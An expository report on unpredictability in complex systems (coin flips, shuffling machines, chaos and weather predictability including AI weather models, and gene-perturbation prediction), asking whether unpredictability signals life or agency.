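# Unpredictability in Complex Systems, and Whether It Is a Sign of Life or Agency

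## Prediction, measurement, life and agency: the terms of the question

Unpredictability is an observer's failure to forecast a system at a given level of detail. Weather, living cells, human lives, financial markets and some very short computer programs are all unpredictable, for different reasons. People also tend to infer life or agency from unpredictability, so a machine that behaves in surprising ways can seem alive or seem to want something. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "random", "alive" and "agent" mean, and in everyday use each word combines properties that can occur separately.

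### A coin in the air

A system is the part of the world someone is trying to forecast. Its state is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, and its rule of change determines how one state leads to the next. For a flipped coin, the state at launch includes the coin's height, the face on top, the push from the thumb and the spin. The rule is Newtonian mechanics. A measurement records part of the state, usually with some error. A forecast applies a model of the rule to the measurement to predict a later state, often with a probability.

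A coin flip, which most people treat as pure chance, is a deterministic process according to the standard physical account set out in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023). It looks random because launches vary slightly, and a small difference is enough to change which face lands up. When experimenters control the launch precisely and keep out disturbances, the coin lands the same way each time.

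Bartoš and colleagues tested a refinement of that account. Earlier researchers had noticed that coins wobble when people flip them. They calculated that a wobbling coin spends slightly more of its flight with its starting face up, and predicted that it would land on that face about 51% of the time. In the test, 48 people flipped coins of 44 kinds 350,757 times, mostly on video, and noted the starting side. The coins landed on the side they started on in 50.8% of flips and came up heads in 50.0%.

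So the right forecast for a flip depends on who is making it. Someone who does not see the starting side can do no better than even odds, and seeing it gives only a very small edge. Someone who also knows the flipper's same-side rate may do better still, since individual rates ran from 48.7% to 60.1% (the top figure comes from 2,800 flips by one person). An experimenter who precisely controls the launch can be close to certain.

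Predictability also depends on the level of detail. Nobody in the study could reliably predict a single flip, but a forecaster could have predicted with great confidence that between 49.8% and 50.2% of the flips would land heads. Describing a system by its averages or large-scale features, without the fine detail, is called coarse-graining, and it often makes an unpredictable system predictable.

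### Unpredictable to whom?

Playing cards make the dependence on the observer easier to see. *Analysis of casino shelf shuffling machines* (Diaconis, Fulman and Holmes, 2011) evaluates a new shuffler at the request of the casino supplier that made it. The machine dealt each card onto one of ten shelves, chosen at random, and placed it above or below the cards already there with equal probability. It then stacked the ten piles into one deck. The supplier hoped that a single pass would be enough, and its engineers' own tests had looked satisfactory.

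The mathematicians calculated the exact probability of every possible final order and concluded that the machine had flaws. The company needed more convincing, so the mathematicians explained the result with a game. A player goes through the deck, guessing each card before seeing it. With a well-shuffled deck, the chance of a correct guess is 1/52 for the first card, 1/51 for the second, and so on up to 1 for the last, which adds up to about 4½ correct guesses on average. With a deck from the machine, a knowledgeable player could average about 9½.

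The extra five correct guesses come from traces of the original order. Each shelf keeps rising or falling runs of cards, so a good player guesses the nearest remaining card in the direction of the latest rise or fall. Diaconis and colleagues conjectured that no strategy does better on average. Luo (2026), in *Optimal complete-feedback card guessing under nonincreasing valley weights*, proved this for every deck size and number of shelves. So 9½ is the highest possible average for a player who knows the machine's design and the starting order but sees each card only as it is dealt.

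With the same deck, a player who picks blindly among the remaining cards still averages 4½ correct guesses, while someone who watched each card go onto its shelf gets all 52 right. The scores differ because the observers have different data and models.

Computing power is the third thing that can differ. The shuffler took its random choices from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that uses a starting value, called a seed, to calculate a sequence that looks random. Anyone with the program and the seed could have worked out the final order before the first card moved. An observer without the seed could try every possible one, but for a well-designed generator this would take too much computation to be practical. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds a theory of information on this point, defining random information as the part an observer with limited computing power cannot predict.

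*On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) objects to an earlier definition that tied prediction to a particular predictor using a particular theory. Under such a definition, unpredictability might reflect only the predictor's ignorance. Someone who has never heard of a better theory may fail to foresee an event, but this does not settle whether the event is predictable in principle. This is right, and the observer-relative definition can accommodate it by treating "unpredictable in principle" as the limiting case, in which the observer has complete data, a correct model and as much computation as any algorithm could use. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) instead builds the observer's limits into the formal model. Real forecasters never reach the ideal limit, so the relative notion is usually the relevant one.

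### Four ways a forecast can fail

Forecasts fail because forecasters lack data, a good model or enough computing power, or because the outcome is truly random.

Data can be incomplete because the observer omits some variables, records others with error, or samples too coarsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes an idealised billiard ball bouncing around a table with a rounded obstacle. The ball's motion looks random if an observer records only which quarter of the table it is in, once every 30 seconds, but far from random if the observer records which two-centimetre square it is in, ten times a second.

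A model can be wrong about the rule, as the older account of coin flipping was when it left out the wobble. It can also describe the system in unsuitable terms. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, give the example of a square wave, a very regular signal that jumps back and forth between two levels. An observer who represents it as a sum of smooth waves needs infinitely many of them, and any finite sum produces errors.

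The card player without the seed lacks the computing power to predict the cards. Too little computing power can prevent prediction even when nothing is hidden, and the clearest example is a simple program called Rule 30. True chance is a different kind of obstacle, because the present state doesn't determine the outcome and even the best-equipped observer could only give a probability.

Crutchfield and Feldman count five sources of apparent randomness, including the tendency of some systems to amplify small fluctuations into large effects. The fourfold scheme does not count amplification as a separate source, because in a deterministic system it would not hinder an observer with perfect data and unlimited computation. But it does determine how much imperfect data harms a forecast. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability* that long-range forecasts are possible only if the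 rule of change does not enlarge the initial error too quickly.

Crutchfield and Feldman add that most natural phenomena involve almost all of these sources of unpredictability at once, as a coin flip does. Nobody measures the launch, the usual model ignores the wobble, and there is barely a second to calculate the result. True chance may also play a part, since some physicists and philosophers attribute some of the variation in coin-flipping experiments to quantum effects. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because they have different remedies. Better instruments don't correct a bad model, and nothing removes true chance.

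### Deterministic and random

A system is deterministic if its present state and its rules fix its entire future. It is random, in the strict sense, if the same state can lead to different outcomes. People also use "random" for anything without a visible pattern, and a deterministic system can be random in that looser sense, as a pseudorandom number generator is.

For finite forecasters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". The two are easy to confuse, partly because of a famous passage by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature at one instant and so had no uncertainty about the future. That intellect has perfect data and unlimited powers of calculation, and no one inside the world has either. Card players, for example,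 may be unable to predict the order of the cards even when the shuffle is deterministic. Conversely, on the usual reading of quantum theory, a single radioactive atom decays by chance, yet physicists forecast the decay of a large lump of the same material with great accuracy.

Observation alone may not show whether a system is deterministic or random. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from mathematical results about chaotic systems that some processes fit a deterministic and a random description equally well, no matter how many observations we make. John Winnie disputed the philosophical conclusion, pointing out that finer observation can reveal the deterministic mechanism. Even quantum theory does not settle whether true chance exists, because the physicist David Bohm's version of it is deterministic. Patternless behaviour therefore gives an observer little reason to infer true chance,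 and inferring something more ambitious, such as a will, requires other evidence.

### Life and agency

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. An appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 proposals, the earliest from 1855. The best known, from a NASA working group in the 1990s, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution." NASA's *Life on Other Planets* presents this as a non-binding working definition, which the agency does not use to design missions. *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the "NASA Definition" of Life* (Cowing, 2026) reports the complaint that it is imprecise and hard to apply, and the reply that it captures features researchers care about.

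This report uses a close variant of that definition, in which life is a self-maintaining chemical organisation able to take part in evolution. Self-maintaining things can still eat. According to *Q&A*, an article on synthetic biology, the NASA panel meant only that no intelligent keeper has to provide the food. Mules are a well-known problem for the evolutionary part of the definition, because they are plainly alive but almost always sterile. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* (Chodasewicz, 2013) argues that this objection fails. The simplest reply is that the kind of organisation must evolve, as that of horses and donkeys does, but not every individual has to breed.

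Agency is the capacity to act towards an outcome and adjust when circumstances change. This definition is loose enough that a thermostat meets it on a generous reading. Researchers have proposed stricter formal criteria, but the broad definition is enough to show that life and agency are different properties.

Many seeds lose so much water as they mature that the contents of their cells turn glassy and chemical reactions almost stop (El-Maarouf-Bouteau, 2022, *The Seed and the Metabolism Regulation*). At around 8% water, instruments detect no oxygen use. A seed in this state does not pursue anything or adjust to anything, yet it can resume living much later. Waterworth, Balobaid and West (2024), in *Seed longevity and genome damage*, cite date palm seeds about 2,000 years old, from the site of King Herod's palace near Jerusalem, that germinated and grew into trees.

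The seed is an imperfect example. El-Maarouf-Bouteau holds that a seed without metabolism fails the usual definitions of a living organism, even though it carries an embryo ready to live once water returns. Calling the seed alive, as most people would, means counting an organisation that has paused and can restart. The classification also covers only the dry period, since a wet seed that times its germination by outside cues is doing something closer to adjusting.

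A chess program is the opposite case. It selects moves that lead towards checkmate, and selects different ones when the opponent does something unexpected. The program meets the working definition of agency because it does this adjusting itself, although the aim arguably belongs to the programmer. It has no metabolism, maintains no body and belongs to no evolving population of organisms.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all, is a third question. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, quoted by Thought Economics, considers the NASA definition perfectly adequate for research into the origins of life and adds that it has nothing to do with consciousness. The definition of agency does not require consciousness either, so a chess program can meet it whether or not it has any experience.

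### Three claims in one question

The question "Does unpredictability imply agency?" can mean three different things, and answering one does not settle the others. The question "Does unpredictability imply life?" divides in the same way.

Unpredictability alone is not sufficient for agency, because a coin toss is unpredictable and a coin has no aims. A defender of the sufficiency reading can narrow it, for instance to behaviour that stays unpredictable even with complete information, and testing the narrower versions requires harder cases than the coin. The defender must also specify an observer, because agency, as defined above, belongs to a system, whereas unpredictability is a relation between a system and someone trying to forecast it. If being unpredictable to just anybody were enough, a casino's shuffled deck would be an agent for the player but not for someone who had watched the shuffle.

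On another reading, unpredictability is necessary for agency, so nothing predictable is an agent. Coins and cards are not counterexamples to this claim, but a single agent whose behaviour someone can forecast would be. Whether the claim fails may again depend on who the forecaster is and how much detail the forecast must include.

The weakest reading is that unpredictability is evidence, something that makes agency more likely without guaranteeing it. This can be true even if both of the stronger claims are false. In terms of probability, unpredictable behaviour U is evidence for agency A when

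P(U | A) > P(U | not A),

that is, when agents are more likely than non-agents to behave unpredictably. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one object in ten is an agent and that nine agents in ten surprise the observer. If eight non-agents in ten do so as well, a surprise raises the probability of agency from 10% to about 11%. If only one non-agent in ten does, the same surprise raises it to 50%. A good deal therefore depends on the comparison. Among clocks and stones, an object that keeps surprising people stands out, and among dice and thunderstorms it does not.

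## Weather: small errors that grow and small scales that go unmeasured

Meteorologists know the main physical laws of the atmosphere, measure its state around the clock and run the equations on very large computers. Even so, by the late 2010s their forecasts were useful only to about ten days ahead, after gaining roughly a day per decade (Brisch and Kantz, 2019, *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*). Soon after that, a forecast reaches the predictability horizon, the time beyond which it does no better than the long-run average for the season.

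Forecasters can predict the weather only a short time ahead because small errors in the measured starting state grow, and they grow fastest in motions too small to measure.

### A number that keeps doubling

The growth of errors is easiest to follow in a much simpler system called the doubling map. This rule, which involves no chance, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2 (the fractional part of 1.2), then 0.4, 0.8 and so on.

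Suppose the true starting number is 0.301 but an observer measures it as 0.300. The error of 0.001 doubles at each step, and after eight steps it is 0.256, about a quarter of the whole range. One step later the forecast is 0.6 and the true value is 0.112. With an instrument a thousand times finer, the observer would start with an error of 0.000001, which would reach about a quarter of the range after 18 steps. That is only ten steps later, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

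In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping only the fractional part drops the digit that has crossed the binary point. Each step therefore removes one digit of the starting number. If an observer knows only the first twenty digits, then after twenty steps everything the system does depends on digits that nobody measured.

A deterministic system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially in this way while the system itself stays within bounds. Boffetta and colleagues give a general formula for how far ahead someone can forecast it:

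horizon ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the starting state, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The remaining quantity, λ, is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two almost identical starting states separate:

λ = lim (t→∞) lim (δ(0)→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0))

To calculate λ, one follows two states separated by a vanishingly small gap for a long time, then divides the logarithm of the gap's growth by the time elapsed. In the doubling map the gap doubles at each step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With a starting error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.25, the formula gives a horizon of eight steps, as in the example.

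The starting error appears only inside a logarithm in this formula, so even much better measurements extend the forecast horizon only a little. But Brisch and Kantz point out that the horizon goes to infinity as the starting error goes to zero, so ordinary chaos sets no absolute limit on forecasting.

### Lorenz's two results

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz brought this kind of behaviour to the attention of weather forecasters in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* notes that the paper never uses the word "chaos". Lorenz started from laboratory experiments in which water in a rotating basin, heated steadily at the rim and cooled near the centre, sometimes flowed in irregular patterns that never repeated. Some researchers had attributed such irregularity to irregular or random driving. Lorenz used three equations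 for a layer of fluid heated from below to show that steady driving is enough to produce it.

The paper also argues in general terms that such flows are hard to predict. The system stays within bounds, so its state eventually comes very close to one it has been in before. If close states stayed close, the system would roughly repeat its earlier behaviour from then on. In a system that never settles into repetition, close states must therefore move apart. Lorenz concluded that "two states differing by imperceptible amounts" may evolve into considerably different ones. Since observations always contain some error, an acceptable forecast of the weather at a moment in the distant future may be impossible.

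Lorenz made a stronger claim six years later, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). The 1963 equations describe one simple pattern of flow, but the atmosphere contains motions of very different sizes. Areas of high and low pressure are thousands of kilometres across and last for days, while clouds change within minutes or hours. Errors in small, fast features double sooner than those in large, slow ones and spread to the larger features around them.

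As an invented example, suppose an error takes four days to spread from features 500 kilometres across to features 1,000 kilometres across, two days to spread from 250 to 500, one day from 125 to 250, and so on. A forecaster who measures everything perfectly down to 500 kilometres can predict the 1,000-kilometre features for four days before the error reaches them. Measuring down to 250 kilometres extends this to six days, and measuring down to 125 extends it to seven. Each further improvement adds half as much time as the one before, so the total never reaches eight days.

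Even the slightest error in measuring the present state then makes the future unpredictable after a limited time, and better measurements cannot extend that time indefinitely. Lorenz proposed that a fluid of this kind is "observationally indistinguishable" from an indeterministic one, even though its equations are deterministic.

Brisch and Kantz express the idea in a formula. In ordinary chaos a small error E grows at the same proportional rate whatever its size. They suppose instead that the rate is aE^(−β), where a and β are positive constants, so that smaller errors grow faster. The horizon for a starting error E₀ and a tolerated error E_tol is then

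horizon = (E_tol^β − E₀^β) / (aβ),

which approaches the finite value E_tol^β/(aβ) as the starting error shrinks to nothing. To estimate the constants, they used published results from the US National Weather Service's global forecasting model and found a of about 0.1 per day and β of about 0.63. With those values, a starting error of 10% of the maximum gives a horizon of 12.2 days. Reducing the error to 1% extends the horizon to 15.0 days and reducing it to 0.1% extends it to 15.7, while a forecaster with an infinitely small error would get 15.9.

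The fit is suggestive but not strong evidence about the real atmosphere. Brisch and Kantz read the data points off another team's graph, and they say they lack the skills and resources to study real forecasts. The points also come from a single model, and no computer model contains the infinitely small motions that the formula requires.

Forecasters can predict a storm several days ahead even though tiny errors grow so fast. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, explain this by following errors after they have stopped being tiny. An error in the position of small clouds soon stops growing, because the forecast of their position is already completely wrong. The total error then grows at the slower pace of errors in the large features. In a toy model of the atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, they found a growth rate of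 about 9.9 for very small errors and about 0.5 for errors larger than the typical small-scale fluctuation. Using the first number in the standard formula would badly underestimate how long the large features stay predictable.

Other researchers accept Lorenz's 1969 theory more readily than the model behind it. The main objection, as Rotunno and Snyder (2008) report in *A generalization of Lorenz's model*, is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a type of turbulence that does not suit it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. In practice, regional weather forecasts may therefore often fail because of errors in the large features, well before any disturbance has spread up from the smallest ones.

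### Where the two-week limit came from

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory shows predictability must decay, but not how fast. The first estimates of the rate came from computer models, as did the well-known claim that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues on the feasibility of a worldwide observing programme, though people often credit it to Lorenz's 1969 work. Charney's group ran several models of the global atmosphere twice each, from slightly different starting states, and measured how fast the two runs drew apart. In the model they considered most realistic, which Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, small errors doubled about every five days. They extrapolated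 a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If errors always doubled at that rate, each halving of the starting error would add five days to the forecast horizon, as in the doubling map. The 1966 figure therefore depends on the assumed starting error, whereas the limit in Lorenz's 1969 theory does not. The two claims are easy to confuse because both are expressed in weeks.

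The two-week figure was not very firm. In some of the 1966 experiments, predictability in the northern hemisphere disappeared only after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the kind of error the researchers introduced. Lorenz at one point suggested "perhaps three weeks" and warned that the assumptions behind this were hard to defend. Arakawa later saw no reason for a fixed number, since the limit should vary with the season, the region and the size of the weather feature. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares the limit to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady pace, because both are reasonable extrapolations from experience rather than laws of physics.

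Newer models have nevertheless tended to produce similar estimates. In *Predictability limit* (2019), the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues gave leading forecast models almost perfect starting data and found an average limit of about two weeks, up to five days beyond what forecasts achieved at the time. Simulations detailed enough to represent individual storm systems have since raised the estimate to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

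Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a far longer recent estimate by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth, who put the upper limit at about 129 days. They reason that quantum randomness in incoming sunlight gradually destroys the atmosphere's record of its earlier state, and that no predictability remains once sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere. Because this is an upper limit, the real horizon could be much shorter. The argument also depends on equating the replacement of energy with the loss of information, an idea that Toth says came to the researchers intuitively.

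All these limits apply to day-to-day weather, but some slower features remain predictable for much longer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives the example of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that forecasters can predict skilfully at long range despite the fast growth of small errors. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results, called an ensemble, to estimate probabilities. Averaging an ensemble cancels some of the random error, and by one estimate this keeps forecasts useful for up to about 23 days.

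### Starting states found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenged the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They asked whether any starting state, found by any method, would make a model follow the actual weather for longer than two weeks.

They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. It is a neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting millions of internal numbers to fit examples. Its examples came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, calculates the state six hours after the second, and repeats the process using its own output.

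For each case, Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from the ERA5 record of the atmosphere at the chosen time to forecast the next two days. They compared the forecast with what had happened and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would alter the error, which is straightforward with a neural network. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times. Once the first two days fitted well, they extended the forecast by three days and continued adjusting the starting state.

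They did this for 732 starting times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, fitting two weeks of weather in each case. Ten days ahead, the average squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 states. Improvements ranged from 77% to 91% across all starting times.

For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days of weather. They measured how closely the forecast departures from normal matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and meteorologists conventionally treat 0.6 as the limit of useful skill. The forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and kept statistically detectable skill until day 33.

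A starting state that works this well might be closer to the truth than ERA5 is, or it might contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own. To separate the two explanations, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The adjustments reduced the four-day forecast error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states and leaves out some of the adjusted variables. Still, much of the gain is probably specific to GraphCast, as the researchers acknowledge.

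The larger difficulty is that the method requires knowledge of the future. To find a good starting state for 1 March, Vonich and Hakim needed the weather record for the rest of March. The doubling map shows how much such knowledge helps. For any sequence of thirty results, each either "above one half" or "below one half", some starting number produces exactly that sequence. Anyone who already has the sequence can write the number down, because the results are its binary digits. Finding the same number by measurement would require an accuracy of about one part in a billion.

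GraphCast is much less flexible than that. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it has to reproduce, so adjusting it could not make the model fit just any weather. The result therefore shows that a model with these dynamics can stay close to the real atmosphere for about a month. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is at least that predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. If so, Lorenz's 1969 argument matters less in practice than most meteorologists have assumed.

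Forecasters cannot use any of this yet. Fitting longer periods required ever finer adjustments, and Vonich and Hakim had to use higher-precision arithmetic to get beyond two weeks. When they started GraphCast from two almost identical states, the difference doubled about once a day, a rate that multiplies it by about a thousand in ten days. A standard correction would help little, because adding the average of all the adjustments to every starting state reduced errors by only 1–2%. Almost all of the benefit came from changes specific to a single day. Vonich and Hakim describe their result as a proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone can find them in time to make a forecast.

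### Forecasting better with less detail

AI weather models work surprisingly well given how little data they learn from. An older way to forecast from data alone was to search the records for a day like today and see what followed it. One researcher calculated in 1994 that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this success that involves something the models lack.

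The AI models lack what Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the butterfly effect. In popular use the phrase can mean any kind of chaos, after the idea that a butterfly's wings might eventually alter a storm's path, but the researchers use it for the stronger behaviour Lorenz described in 1969, in which smaller errors grow faster. They tested for it by starting each model from several almost identical states and measuring how quickly the winds in the runs diverged. In physics-based models, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, differences of every size grew at the same steady rate, so their chaos resembles that of Lorenz's 1963 equations.

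Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, found that four newer AI models designed to produce ensembles also struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. However, the test covered forecasts from only one date, in June 2021.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. ERA5 leaves out motions smaller than a few tens of kilometres, and most AI models use it only at intervals of 6 to 24 hours, so the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest are largely absent. A network trained on such data can learn how those motions usually affect the large ones without representing each of them or reproducing the rapid growth of errors they cause.

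To test this, the researchers used another of Lorenz's toy atmospheres, in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motions. They trained twelve networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. In the networks trained on all the variables, at the shortest interval, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the toy atmosphere itself, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

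Pangu-Weather allowed a test on real weather because its developers had trained four separate versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, errors began to grow in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, and the time over which forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

This second test is weaker evidence about the cause than the toy atmosphere, where the researchers could change which variables the networks saw and keep the design the same. The one-hour version has to run on its own output 24 times to cover a day, so its mistakes have many more chances to accumulate, which alone could explain some of the lost skill. It also produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, and they do not claim that the model's behaviour is the true butterfly effect.

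Another finding supports the same explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, calculating yesterday's state from today's. A physics-based model fails at this almost immediately, because friction and similar processes smooth out differences as time runs forward and so magnify every small error in reverse. An AI model trained on ERA5 stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The network has evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that loses less information over time.

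Missing detail can therefore help or harm a forecast. Forecasts of the doubling map fail because of digits nobody measured. The AI weather model does better without fine detail because it only has to predict large patterns, and the average effect of small motions is enough for that. Coarser descriptions also make some cellular automata, the family of simple programs that includes Rule 30, easier to predict. Physics-based weather models, however, usually gain from finer detail, because they otherwise depend on rough formulas for whatever their grid leaves out.

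AI models do poorly on extremes unlike anything in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small-scale physics is part of the reason. Their work also complicates the case for month-long predictability, because the forecasts behind it came from GraphCast, one of the models without a butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim can reply that they checked their forecasts against real weather, and that large weather patterns may behave more like a model in which small-scale errors don't grow explosively. To decide between these views, researchers would need to know how strongly small errors disturb large weather patterns in the real atmosphere, and they still disagree about that.

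### Unpredictable, but not alive or an agent

A storm is unpredictable without being alive or an agent. If Lorenz was right in 1969, a storm several weeks away would stay unpredictable however finely anyone measured the atmosphere, so unpredictability would not be sufficient for agency even if we set aside coins and cards and counted only this stricter kind. A hurricane also keeps a recognisable form for days by drawing energy from warm water, so in a loose sense it maintains itself. But it is a pattern of moving air and water, with no chemical organisation that could evolve, and it passes nothing on to later hurricanes. Over land it loses its source of energy and weakens, and it does nothing to get back to the sea.

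## Cells: forecasting from partial causal data

Biologists have published measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in single cells, covering millions of cells, but they still often cannot predict what a cell will do when one of its genes is switched off. Unlike weather forecasters, who know the main equations but lack precise starting data, biologists are missing much of the rules that govern a cell, because they do not know which genes control which others. They may never learn this by watching undisturbed cells.

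### Two genes that always agree

A gene is "on" when the cell copies it into RNA, the molecule that usually carries instructions for making a protein. Suppose a researcher examines two genes, X and Y, in many cells, and finds both on in half the cells and both off in the other half.

At least three simple models produce these data. In model A, X switches on Y. In model B, an unmeasured regulator switches on both genes, and neither gene affects the other. In model C, Y switches on X. The models differ only in what happens when someone knocks out (disables) a gene.

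| Model | Undisturbed cells | X knocked out | Y knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X switches on Y | Both on in half, both off in half | Y always off | X on in half |
| B: hidden regulator switches on both | Both on in half, both off in half | Y on in half | X on in half |
| C: Y switches on X | Both on in half, both off in half | Y on in half | X always off |

A knockout is an intervention, which changes one variable from outside. An observation records the variable as it varies by itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with the word "do":

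P(Y on | X off) = 0 in both A and B

P(Y on | do(X off)) = 0 in A, but 1/2 in B

The first line describes cells in which X happens to be off. In model B, X is off in such a cell because the regulator is off, so Y is off too. The second line describes cells in which the researcher has disabled X. Disabling X does not affect the regulator, which is still on half the time and still switches on Y.

The regulator in model B is a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that affects two measured ones and so makes them vary together. Because such a regulator may exist, the effect of knocking out X is non-identifiable from the observations, meaning that models that fit the observations equally well predict different effects. The three models would still fit equally well after perfect measurements of a million more undisturbed cells.

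Experiments can distinguish the three models. Knocking out X separates A from the other two, and knocking out Y then separates B from C. A researcher who cannot do the experiments needs assumptions instead. Assuming there is no hidden common cause rules out model B, and if X always comes on a few minutes before Y, model C is ruled out too. Without that assumption, the timing would leave model B possible, since a hidden regulator might switch on X first and Y later.

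Sometimes an inherited variant disables X in some cells, and the researcher can check whether Y is ever on in them. This works as well as a knockout if the variant affects Y only through X and is equally common whether the regulator is on or off, but the data may not show whether those conditions hold. Measuring the regulator might also help, but only if X is sometimes off when the regulator is on, so that the researcher can compare those cells with the rest.

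### Predicting experiments that nobody has done

Biologists now run such experiments in bulk. In a method called Perturb-seq, they alter different genes in different cells of one large pool, then read each cell's RNA to see how all its other genes responded. They usually alter the genes with CRISPR, which can disable a chosen gene, turn it down (a "knockdown") or turn it up.

Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and *VCBench* (2026) notes that the same change can have different effects in different cell types. No laboratory can test every combination, so researchers train models on the results of existing experiments and use the models to predict the results of the rest. Such a model is often called a virtual cell.

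Some of these models are foundation models, large neural networks that first learn general patterns from the RNA of millions of cells, most of them not experimentally altered. Their developers hoped that the networks would learn how genes are related and could then predict the effect of altering a gene.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models (neural networks with many layers), five of which were foundation models. Their first test used data from an experiment in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells that laboratories grow indefinitely. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had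 them predict the results for the remaining 62 pairs. They repeated this with five different random splits of the pairs.

The main competitor was simple arithmetic. To predict a pair, it adds the effects of the two genes measured separately:

activity with both changed = activity with the first + activity with the second − normal activity

If a third gene normally has an activity of 10, and altering the first gene raises it to 14 and altering the second raises it to 12, the predicted activity when both are altered is 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. (The real calculation uses logarithms of the measured RNA.) Every deep learning model made substantially larger errors than this simple addition.

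Simple addition does well partly because genes seldom combine in surprising ways. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from it among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. A model that captured how genes interact should have an advantage in these cases, since addition misses all of them by definition. But none of the deep learning models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from normal cells.

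A second test, in K562 and a line of human retinal cells called RPE1, used single genes that were never altered in the training data. No deep learning model consistently beat the simplest baseline, which in this test was the average response to all the alterations in the training data. In the first test, three of the models had made almost the same prediction for most genes regardless of which genes were altered.

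The best method in the second test was a simple linear model that used information from Perturb-seq experiments in the other cell line. Information from foundation models trained on ordinary cells helped much less. The two-gene example would lead one to expect this, since data from interventions can settle questions that observations leave open. But the result doesn't prove that the interventions made the difference, because the Perturb-seq data also resembled the test more closely in other ways. The study used only four datasets, all from lines that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe as cancer cells, which carry many mutations.

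These results look worse than earlier ones partly because the comparisons are harder. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the models, compared its single-gene predictions with those of another neural network, a baseline that predicted no change, and a baseline that spread the effect along an estimated network of genes. It did not compare them with the average response. Many alterations cause similar changes, so a model can beat the no-change baseline without capturing anything specific to the altered gene.

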